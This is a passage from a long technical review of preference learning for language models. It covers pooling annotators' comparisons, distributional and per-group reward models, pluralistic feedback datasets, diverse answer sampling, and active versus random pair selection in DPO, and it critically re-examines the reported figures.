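The option that wins the most comparisons is not always the one with the highest average value, because some people care about a choice much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. For a minority, this information could determine whether they can afford college. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would favour leaving the information out.

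A single teacher's mistakes can show how strongly that teacher feels, but pooling answers from different teachers hides this. Suppose everyone in one population prefers A to B by 0.4 points, while in another, 63% prefer A by 3 points and 37% prefer B by 8. If β is 1, A wins about 60% of the comparisons in both populations. But on average, the first population prefers A by 0.4 points and the second prefers B by about 1.1.

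Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two types of people, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which option has the higher average reward, however many comparisons it collects. The learner needs some information about who answered.

The least demanding solution is to record which answers came from the same person. With two linked answers per person, a learner can estimate how much people differ about a pair of responses. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to make an approximate correction to DPO.

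If every type of person labels every pair, an exact version of DPO is possible, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the odds that one person chooses A over B are exp(d), where d is how much more that person values A. The odds of everyone choosing A, compared with everyone choosing B, are the product of the individual odds:

exp(d₁)·exp(d₂)·…·exp(dₙ) = exp(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

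The exponent is n times the average difference in reward, which is what the learner needs. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of teacher, no training loss of this kind can also use split decisions and still guarantee finding the best policy. The method therefore relies entirely on unanimous answers, but an active selector tends to avoid the pairs that produce them.

They tested this version on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using three types of simulated users who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. The model agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs when trained on unanimous labels, compared with 67.4% when trained with ordinary DPO on anonymous labels. But to obtain the unanimous labels, the researchers had the simulated users answer each question repeatedly until all three agreed, which real people with firm opinions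 might never do. As a more practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging their scores and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the answers, but someone has to identify the types and pay for the additional models.

### Learning a range of rewards

A reward model can also learn how much people disagree without knowing who they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance of preferring A to B is

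P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large s.

They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. The reward model had no information about which instruction applied to which comparison, but its output still showed the conflict. The text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the two combined.

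The researchers then used the learned ranges to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. A second distributional version, which gives each answer a probability for every level of reward, did so for 32%. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the figure fell to 13%. This method chose the more helpful answer to ordinary questions 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers compared scores for existing answers and did not use the scores to train a chatbot.

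Cautious scoring works here because the contested answers are harmful. It would also penalise information about Pell Grants, since users disagree about how useful that information is. A project would have to look at what people disagree about before deciding to penalise disagreement.

The ranges also lack a fixed unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The size of a range is therefore hard to interpret or compare with another model's, although the same answer still has the best cautious score. They solve this by adding two labels per answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. This improved reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed.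 But the added labels came from other reward models and from language model judges, which may have biases of their own.

### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

If developers know which answers came from the same person, they can train a separate reward model for each group of users and decide openly how to combine the models. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds the groups in much the same way as *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, by alternately assigning users to a fixed number of reward models and retraining those models. In its main test, GPT-4 simulated 60 users, each with one of two sets of preferences, and the procedure sorted all the users correctly by the fourth round.

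The algorithm then trains one policy for everybody. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under that group's own reward model and updates the policy to increase that reward.

For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained single reward models on different ratios of the two groups. The table shows how often each reward model predicted a group's choices, and how often that group's preferences favoured the trained language model over the original.

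| Method and group ratio | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

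Even with a minority of one third, the single reward model's accuracy for that group fell below 50%. Training the language model on the reward model's scores then made it worse for the minority.

The benefit of MaxMin itself is less certain. Its users appear to have been evenly split, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where it gained 1.5 points for one group and 8 for the other. For two other pairs of groups, it gained between 0.8 and 2.9 points. Each win rate comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for people.

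Shirali and colleagues object to the max-min rule itself. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each group's zero point is arbitrary, yet it affects which group counts as worst off. Suppose option 1 is worth 5 to one group and 2 to the other, and option 2 is worth 3 to both. The lowest value is 2 for option 1 and 3 for option 2, so the rule chooses option 2. Adding 10 to all of the second group's values would not change any of its comparisons, but the lowest values would then be 5 and 3, and the rule would choose option 1.

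Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average avoids this problem. However, an average gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because a reward model cannot separate β from the strength of a preference, and so these people appear to care more. A project could also make the max-min rule usable by measuring each group's improvement over the original language model, which gives all the groups the same zero point. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

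### Disagreement or noise

One objection to all these methods is that much disagreement is only noise. People misread answers and click carelessly, and learning a separate reward for each pattern of mistakes would waste data. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory supports part of this objection. An ordinary reward model ranks the options correctly if everyone shares the same values and their errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option.

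In that case, a method that steadies a single reward model may be enough, such as the one Xue and colleagues designed in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*. Their reward model converts each situation and action into a probability distribution over a set of hidden variables, then calculates the reward from a sample of those variables. A strong penalty keeps every distribution close to the same standard one, so contradictory labels cannot make the rewards swing widely. Several such models run in parallel, and those whose distributions move furthest from the standard one get more weight, on the assumption that they have learned more about that situation.

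The new method was tested with 100 simulated annotators, each with a random combination of B-Pref's flaws. On the walking task Walker, PEBBLE's return fell to about half its return with a perfect teacher, while the new method almost matched the perfect-teacher result. On the running task Cheetah, raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 10 and then 100 increased the return from about 200 to 400 and then nearly 600. The method's advantage over PEBBLE also grew as the number of annotators rose from 1 to 10 and then 100.

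Those annotators all had the same goal, so the experiment shows that the method can handle varied mistakes but doesn't show whether it can handle different values. The method's penalty limits how strongly any label can affect the rewards, and the method has no way to distinguish a minority's consistent preference from an error.

People often have good reasons for their different answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. Some people date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A reward model that accepts only one date treats the other as a mistake.

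Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people saw each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more people. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have shown the same pattern. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since many referred to local customs or practical circumstances, which careless clicking would not explain.

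Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test. Suppose 60% of a pool's replies favor answer A and 40% favor answer B. If everyone is unsure and picks A 60% of the time, a person will give the same reply twice in 52% of cases. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, almost everyone will repeat their choice. Twenty repeated questions would usually distinguish these cases, if the project records who answered. The repeats should come late enough that people have forgotten their first reply, and should show the two answers in the opposite order to catch anyone who always clicks on the same side.

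## Feedback from different social groups, and the answers they are shown

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated users who fell into two distinct groups, but real social groups overlap far more. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers, then trained language models on one group's ratings at a time.

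### How much the groups differed

Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer. All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. The researchers generated the answers with a model without a safety filter. For some answers, they told the model to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality.

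In 85% of cases, the people who rated an answer did not all give it the same rating. This is weaker evidence of deep division than it may seem, because small differences between raters could produce a similar figure. If three people each gave an answer its typical rating half of the time, and otherwise went one point higher or lower with equal chance, their ratings would differ in 84% of cases.

The table shows every statistically significant difference between groups, after adjusting for the participants' other characteristics. Ali and colleagues report percentage changes in the odds of a higher rating, which are easy to misread as changes in the rating itself. The last column therefore shows what percentage of the first group would agree that an answer had the quality if 50% of the comparison group did.

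| Groups compared | Quality rated | Change in odds | Would agree, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men with women | Gender stereotyping | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black with White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black with White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
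| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

These seven results come from 70 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold. Only three clearly remain significant after a Bonferroni correction: those for gender stereotyping, for Black participants and sensitivity, and for age. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

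Even where a difference is real, group membership only weakly predicts how a particular person will rate an answer. Under the fitted model, a randomly chosen woman would find an answer more toxic than a randomly chosen man would no more than about 53% of the time, if the scale were fine enough to rule out ties. Agreement within the groups was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in all six groups. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from firm differences of opinion and how much from inconsistent ratings.

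### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When comparing two groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the toxicity of each trained model's answers from 0 to 1 and to judge whether the answers showed emotional awareness.

Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 3.4 points lower (out of 100) than training on men's. The share of emotionally aware answers was 4.7 percentage points higher after training on White participants' ratings than after training on Black participants' ratings. Training on liberals' ratings gave results 5.0 points better than training on conservatives'. All three differences were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01).

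Ali and colleagues call these differences improvements, but that depends on accepting GPT-4o-mini's scores as measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. A model that had perfectly learned what conservatives mean by emotional awareness could still score badly if GPT-4o-mini's scoring used a different definition. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, but this doesn't show that the scores match each group's standard. Having liberals and conservatives each rate both models' answers would be more informative. If each group preferred the model trained on its own feedback, the models would have learned different values. If both groups preferred the same model, one group's ratings would have been more useful for training.

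The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the groups that rated the original answers as more emotionally aware ended up with the lower-scoring models. Generous rating alone could cause this, because a rater who gives two answers the top mark doesn't indicate which is better. Generous raters can therefore provide fewer usable comparisons even if they have the same values as everyone else.

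The p-values also don't account for chance differences in who gave the ratings. All seven models in a condition learned from the same people's ratings, so the tests show that the difference would probably appear in other models trained on those ratings, but not that it would appear with other people from the same groups. The ethnicity comparison relies on 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A useful control would be to split one group in half at random, train models on each half and measure how much the models differ. Because people within each group agreed so little, these models might also differ by a few points.

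### More disagreement or more data

The result most relevant to pooling is about how to handle several people's ratings of the same answer. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much each reduced the toxicity score compared with the untrained model. The five versions were not all the same size, and the label counts in the table were calculated from the paper's description of its methods.

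| Training data | Labels available | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | up to 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | up to 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | up to 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels. The unanimous set was by far the smallest, so its poor result could be due to its size rather than to lost viewpoints.

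The other rows help separate the two explanations. Using one person's rating for each answer doesn't suppress minority views, since a dissenter's rating is as likely to be used as anyone else's, but it did no better than majority voting with the same number of labels. Averaging removes disagreement by giving each answer a single label, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. If preserving dissent were what mattered, using one person's rating should have worked better than averaging.

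Averaging may have worked well because it retains the strength of people's opinions. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1 and the rounded average is 2. Majority voting also suits this dataset badly because ties are common with five possible ratings and about three raters. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so many of the "majority" labels were one person's rating. This fits the similar results for majority voting and for using one person's rating.

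The experiment supports keeping or averaging the ratings over discarding some. The researchers report that keeping every rating consistently beat majority voting, but they give no p-value for the difference. To test whether disagreement itself helps, they would need to compare 1,761 averages with 1,761 labels drawn at random from the full set and spread over fewer answers.

A finer rating scale also appeared to help. The toxicity score fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two. The reported p-value is 0.0141 for five points against two and 0.0140 for five against three. One of these figures may be a misprint, because the second gap is less than half as large and Ali and colleagues call it marginal. Participants used only the five-point scale. The researchers made the other versions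 by merging categories, and they dropped neutral ratings from the binary one, so it had fewer labels as well as less detail.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the training effect was general. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 6.8 percentage points, and training on emotional awareness alone lowered the toxicity score by about 0.15. None of the seven models had the usual safety training, so almost any feedback that favoured decent answers may have made them milder, and more feedback may have strengthened the effect. Two of them also scored no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

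### When the answers are too alike

The researchers in this study deliberately generated answers from different political and moral perspectives, which gave participants something to disagree about. Most projects sample several answers from one or a few models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) investigated whether answers sampled this way differ enough to reveal what people value.

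Researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced.

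Most of these sets used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance. Zhang and colleagues placed each person on both dimensions by averaging that person's choices. They then collected answers to the same prompts from 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge where those answers fell.

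People in every country were spread across all four combinations of values. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ from one another and from the models. The main analysis excludes default answers, which people chose 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a typical American's position on both depends on only five or six choices. People who picked at random would also have been widely scattered around the middle. Each model score is an average over about 42 prompts, which makes the models look more consistent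 than people. When Zhang and colleagues included the default answers, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country remained on the survival side.

The variation was within countries rather than between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were ordinary and apolitical, whereas the World Values Survey covers topics such as God and abortion. For everyday requests, recruiting in more countries may therefore add less variety than expected.

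A varied pool is of little use if the answers all express the same values. Suppose everyone likes clear answers, but half the annotators also like religious language and the other half dislike it. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, let a person's score for an answer be

score = clarity + w·religion

where w is 2 for one half and −2 for the other. If two secular answers differ by 1 in clarity, the religion term is the same for both and cancels out, so everyone picks the clearer one 73% of the time. A thousand more annotators would make the 73% more precise without revealing anything about w. If one answer is religious and the other secular, with a difference of 1 in religion and none in clarity, half the annotators pick the religious answer 88% of the time and the other half pick it 12% of the time.

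The first comparison makes the annotators appear to share the same values. The rate of disagreement therefore depends as much on the answers shown as on the people judging them. The available answers also limit what a learner can gain by choosing its own queries, since no selection rule can find a religious answer if every candidate is secular.

### Writing answers that differ

Candidate answers are usually generated by running the model several times with some randomness, called temperature, in its choice of words. Each answer is independent, so if the model strongly favours one kind of answer, most sets will contain only that kind. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average across the models, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. More randomness did not reliably help, because a model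 can express the same values in many different words.

If 15% of sets contain a traditional answer, the model gives one about 4% of the time. For 60% of sets to contain one, an annotator would have to read about 23 independent answers to each prompt.

Negatively correlated sampling avoids this by making each kind of answer less likely once the set already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this with a short instruction to one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". The instruction did not mention tradition, religion or security, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

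To test whether this helps training, the researchers used the prompts from PRISM, the collection of ratings that Liu and colleagues used to choose teachers. They compared three sets of candidates: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o played an annotator who always preferred the answer closest to one chosen value. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the answers of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to be closer to that value than the original model's answers. A score of 50% means no change.

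| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Sampling from 21 models was hardly better than sampling from one, presumably because the models had such similar defaults. Negatively correlated sampling helped even with secular and self-expressive values, which the ordinary answers already favoured. When all four answers are secular, choosing the most secular one gives the learner very little contrast.

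Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other ways of adapting a model and with a smaller Llama model. In 31 of the 32 cases, negatively correlated answers worked better than answers from 21 models. In the remaining case, they tried to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples, and none of the three sets of answers worked.

GPT-4o supplied the preferences in these tests and also scored the results. The tests are reasonable evidence that ordinary candidate answers can hide a preference, since training on them failed to recover even GPT-4o's own. They are weaker evidence that the new method captures what people want. Each model also learned from a single consistent judge, so the experiments do not show what happens when annotators with opposing values contribute to the same dataset. Sharper contrasts between answers would then reveal more disagreement,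 and a single reward model would still have to combine the conflicting preferences. A model told to represent diverse values may also write caricatures, and annotators may reject a religious answer because it is clumsy rather than because it is religious.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a question. The dataset also records which annotator made each choice, with a median of 67 comparisons per person, so researchers can estimate individual preferences or look for groups with similar ones. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

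### Better evidence, or a right to a say

Neither study settles why a project should want a varied pool. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers give annotators three roles, often without saying which. Annotators may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree. The table sets out what each role implies.

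| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | As error, to remove |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly as error, so a majority vote can be suitable |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | As part of the answer, so keep the proportions |
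| Authority | A random or representative sample | As a conflict to settle by a fair procedure |

If annotators are only extending the designers' judgement, diversity among them has no value in itself, but it can be very valuable as a source of evidence. People with different experience may recognise an insult that others miss, just as a teacher at the sink can see dishes that are hidden from a teacher at the table. A project can test this by checking whether a mixed pool of annotators gives more accurate labels than a uniform pool of the same size.

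Ali and colleagues say that inclusive methods improve safety, but they measure safety with GPT-4o-mini's toxicity scores, so their argument depends on those scores. If the scores were the right standard, their results would also give a project a reason to recruit women and turn men away. That would conflict with the broad representation they argue for, but an argument based only on better scores cannot rule it out. Because agreement within groups is low, a pool balanced by gender and politics may also contain little more variety of judgement than an unbalanced one. A project that wants independent evidence might do better to select people by how they judge a set of test questions.

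On the authority view, people's claim to a say does not depend on whether they judge well, just as citizens can vote without passing an exam. A chatbot used by millions has to take some position on how to discuss religion or gender, and there may be no correct position for experts to find. The people who have to live with the decision then have a reason to want a part in it. Even if leaving out a group's feedback lowered the chatbot's toxicity score, that would not be enough to justify excluding the group.

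Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority, and thinks a group has it only if it is a random or representative sample and the developers agree to be bound by it. One objection is that annotators work for the developers, who choose the questions and can dismiss anyone. Coyne replies that institutions can create bodies with real independence, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. This shows that an independent group of annotators is possible, but a group is not independent if the developer can discard labels it finds inconvenient.

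Neither pool would have much authority, because neither is fully representative. In the first, 54% of participants called themselves liberal or rather liberal, 19% were on the conservative side, and 4% were over 60. Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but every annotator had to know some English. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating even the balanced subset as fully representative. The 15,000 people in their survey were a much better sample, but no model learned from their choices.

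The two views also differ on majority voting. When annotators are estimating what a community thinks, replacing a 60–40 split with a unanimous label discards the division of opinion they were recruited to measure. When they have authority, a majority vote may be legitimate, because it is a familiar way to settle disputes and can give the losing side a reason to accept the result. Coyne adds that this is more convincing when people vote on many issues and the same group does not always lose. A permanent minority would have good grounds to ask for an alternative, such as extra weight or a separate model.

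A project does not have to give annotators the same role for every question. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and designing the process for each. Doctors could check whether medical advice is correct, while a representative group decides how blunt the chatbot should be when it gives bad news. That group would need to see answers that differ, because if all four candidates break the news in the same gentle, secular way, whoever generated them has already made most of the decision.

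## Active against random selection in language model training

Once a project has candidate answers, it must decide which pairs a teacher should compare. Six answers to one prompt make 15 pairs, and a training set contains thousands of prompts. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing the pairs carefully, known as active selection, trains a better language model than drawing them at random, and found no consistent benefit. Several other groups report that active selection reduces the number of labels needed by a third or more. The results differ partly because the groups measured different things.

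### Choosing pairs while the model trains

Ordinary DPO trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons, while online DPO collects new comparisons of the model's own answers during training. At each step, the model writes several answers to every prompt in a batch, a selector picks pairs of answers, a judge marks the better answer in each pair, and DPO updates the model. The updated model writes the next answers, so the comparisons reflect its current behaviour.

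Oh and colleagues took their active selector from earlier work on DPO. It first ranks the prompts by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's answers are:

H(x) ≈ −(1/M)·Σ ln π(y | x), summed over M sampled answers

Here π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing answer y to prompt x. The selector keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. It calculates the implied reward (the log-ratio that DPO uses as a score) for each answer to those prompts and keeps the pairs of answers whose rewards differ most.

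This second stage is unusual because most active selection rules favour pairs that the model rates as nearly equal. Suppose the implied rewards differ by 3, so the model gives one answer a 95% chance of winning. The loss is 0.05 if the judge agrees, which hardly changes the model, and 3.05 if the judge disagrees, which produces a large update. The rule should therefore work well when the model is often confidently wrong. But if the 95% is accurate, the pair provides only about a fifth as much information as an evenly matched one, other things equal.

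The four models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the number before the "B" is the size in billions of parameters. They were trained to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions, the last with prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. Each condition had 10,000 examples, 625 training steps and three seeds. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and rather weak reward model, to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, and included Beaver, which was built for safety, and the stronger Skywork.

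The judge that labelled the training pairs also determined the win rate, which is how often it preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before DPO. As a separate check, Oh and colleagues measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of general ability.

### No consistent gain, at twenty times the running time

Oh and colleagues report results for 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and active selection in 10. The table shows some of the results, including the largest difference in each direction.

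| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
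| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

With the GPT-5 judges, random selection beat active selection in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had win rates of 49% to 52% after training with active selection, so training had barely improved it. Three runs are too few to settle any single comparison, but a large and general advantage for this selector would probably have appeared in at least one of the six.

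Active selection was also slower than random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, because the selector has to generate and score many more answers. An expert's judgement can cost more than three minutes of computing, so a project might accept the delay if it needed fewer labels, but active selection did not reduce the number of labels needed in this experiment.

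Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models need little steering after their initial training and that the answers they generate are already relevant, so a model learns about as much from a random pair of answers as from a chosen one. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the strength of the starting model with everything else fixed. They also tried only one active rule, and its focus on large differences in implied reward may be part of the problem.

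### When the win rate rises and ability falls

Active selection looked most useful for Gemma-2B, a fragile model. When it learned harmlessness from Beaver's labels, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points with random selection but stayed level with active selection. The standard deviation between the random runs was 15.9 points. One run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed would produce those figures, so active selection may have prevented a rare, large loss without improving a typical run.

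The protection did not extend to the instruction-following task, where Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under DeBERTa with active selection but gained 1.1 with random selection. Under Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than 9 points with either rule. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points six times with random selection and three times with active selection. If each of these losses came from one bad run in three, then 6 of 81 runs failed with random selection and 3 of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be chance.

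The win rate can stay high despite such a failure. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver as the judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the judge preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time. An empty answer contains nothing harmful, so a judge built for safety may score it above a poor attempt at a helpful answer. Each such label makes short answers more likely, so the next candidates are even shorter.

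A weak judge can fail in a similar way on other kinds of text. It learned to score from ordinary answers, so its scores for very strange ones are unreliable, and training raises the probability of whatever it overrates. With DeBERTa as the judge, one Llama model answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. With the same judge and random selection, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 98% win rate but lost 5.3 points of accuracy. The judge supplies both the labels and the final score, so answers it overrates also raise the win rate.

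However, the judge did not give every collapsed run a high win rate. Llama's three harmlessness runs with random selection and DeBERTa averaged a win rate of 74%, with a standard deviation of 39 points. Since no win rate can exceed 100%, one run must have ended near 29% and the other two near 96%. The run with the low win rate was presumably the one that lost most of its accuracy.

Entropy may explain why active selection sometimes helped. A model that reliably answers a prompt with silence has almost no entropy on that prompt, so the selector would skip it. But there are simpler ways to stabilise training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found that online training with a reward model also deteriorated after a while. Their method reinforces each answer according to its predicted chance of winning minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to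 that signal prevented the deterioration, even when they drew the pairs of answers at random.

### Saving labels for a reward model

The evidence for active selection is better when the goal is a reward model. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, started with about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already compared. Their method, BAL-PM, could choose which of these labels to reveal. It used an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and scored each pair by

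information gain + β·(entropy of the selected prompts)

The first term is high when the ensemble's members confidently disagree. The second is high for prompts unlike those already in the training set, and β here sets its weight.

The second term matters because labelling happens in batches. The ensemble picks a whole batch before it learns from any of the labels, so information gain alone tends to select many examples that address the same uncertainty. About 30% of the prompts selected this way were repeats, and the method did no better than random selection on the Reddit data. BAL-PM avoided the repeats and needed 33% fewer labels than random selection.

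BAL-PM reduced the number of labels needed by 68% when the same Reddit-trained reward model had to predict people's preferences about news summaries from a second dataset. BAL-PM chose no labels from that dataset, so the larger reduction shows that varied training prompts helped the model with unfamiliar text.

Savings in labels can make a small improvement look large. Over most of the Reddit experiment, the loss fell only from about 0.63 to 0.61, which means the probability that the reward model typically gave to the human choice rose from 53% to 54%. When thousands of extra labels improve the model so little, slightly better selection can replace many of them. Melo and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting reward models.

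*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that the standard statistical criteria choose the wrong pairs for this purpose. One is D-optimal design, which Liu, Shi and Sun used to choose prompts and teachers together. These criteria select the pairs whose difference in reward the learner has estimated least precisely, even if the learner already knows which answer is better.

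Suppose the learner estimates that the gap is 3 for one pair, with a confidence interval from 1 to 5. For another pair the estimate is 0.1, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.7. A rule based on width asks about the first pair, although the whole interval is above zero and the winner is clear. Zhao and Jun instead calculate

remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − |estimated gap|

This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second. In an idealised problem with 100 unrelated kinds of pair, where 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1, a standard criterion needs a number of labels proportional to 10,000. The corresponding number for their rule is 200, apart from constants and logarithmic terms.

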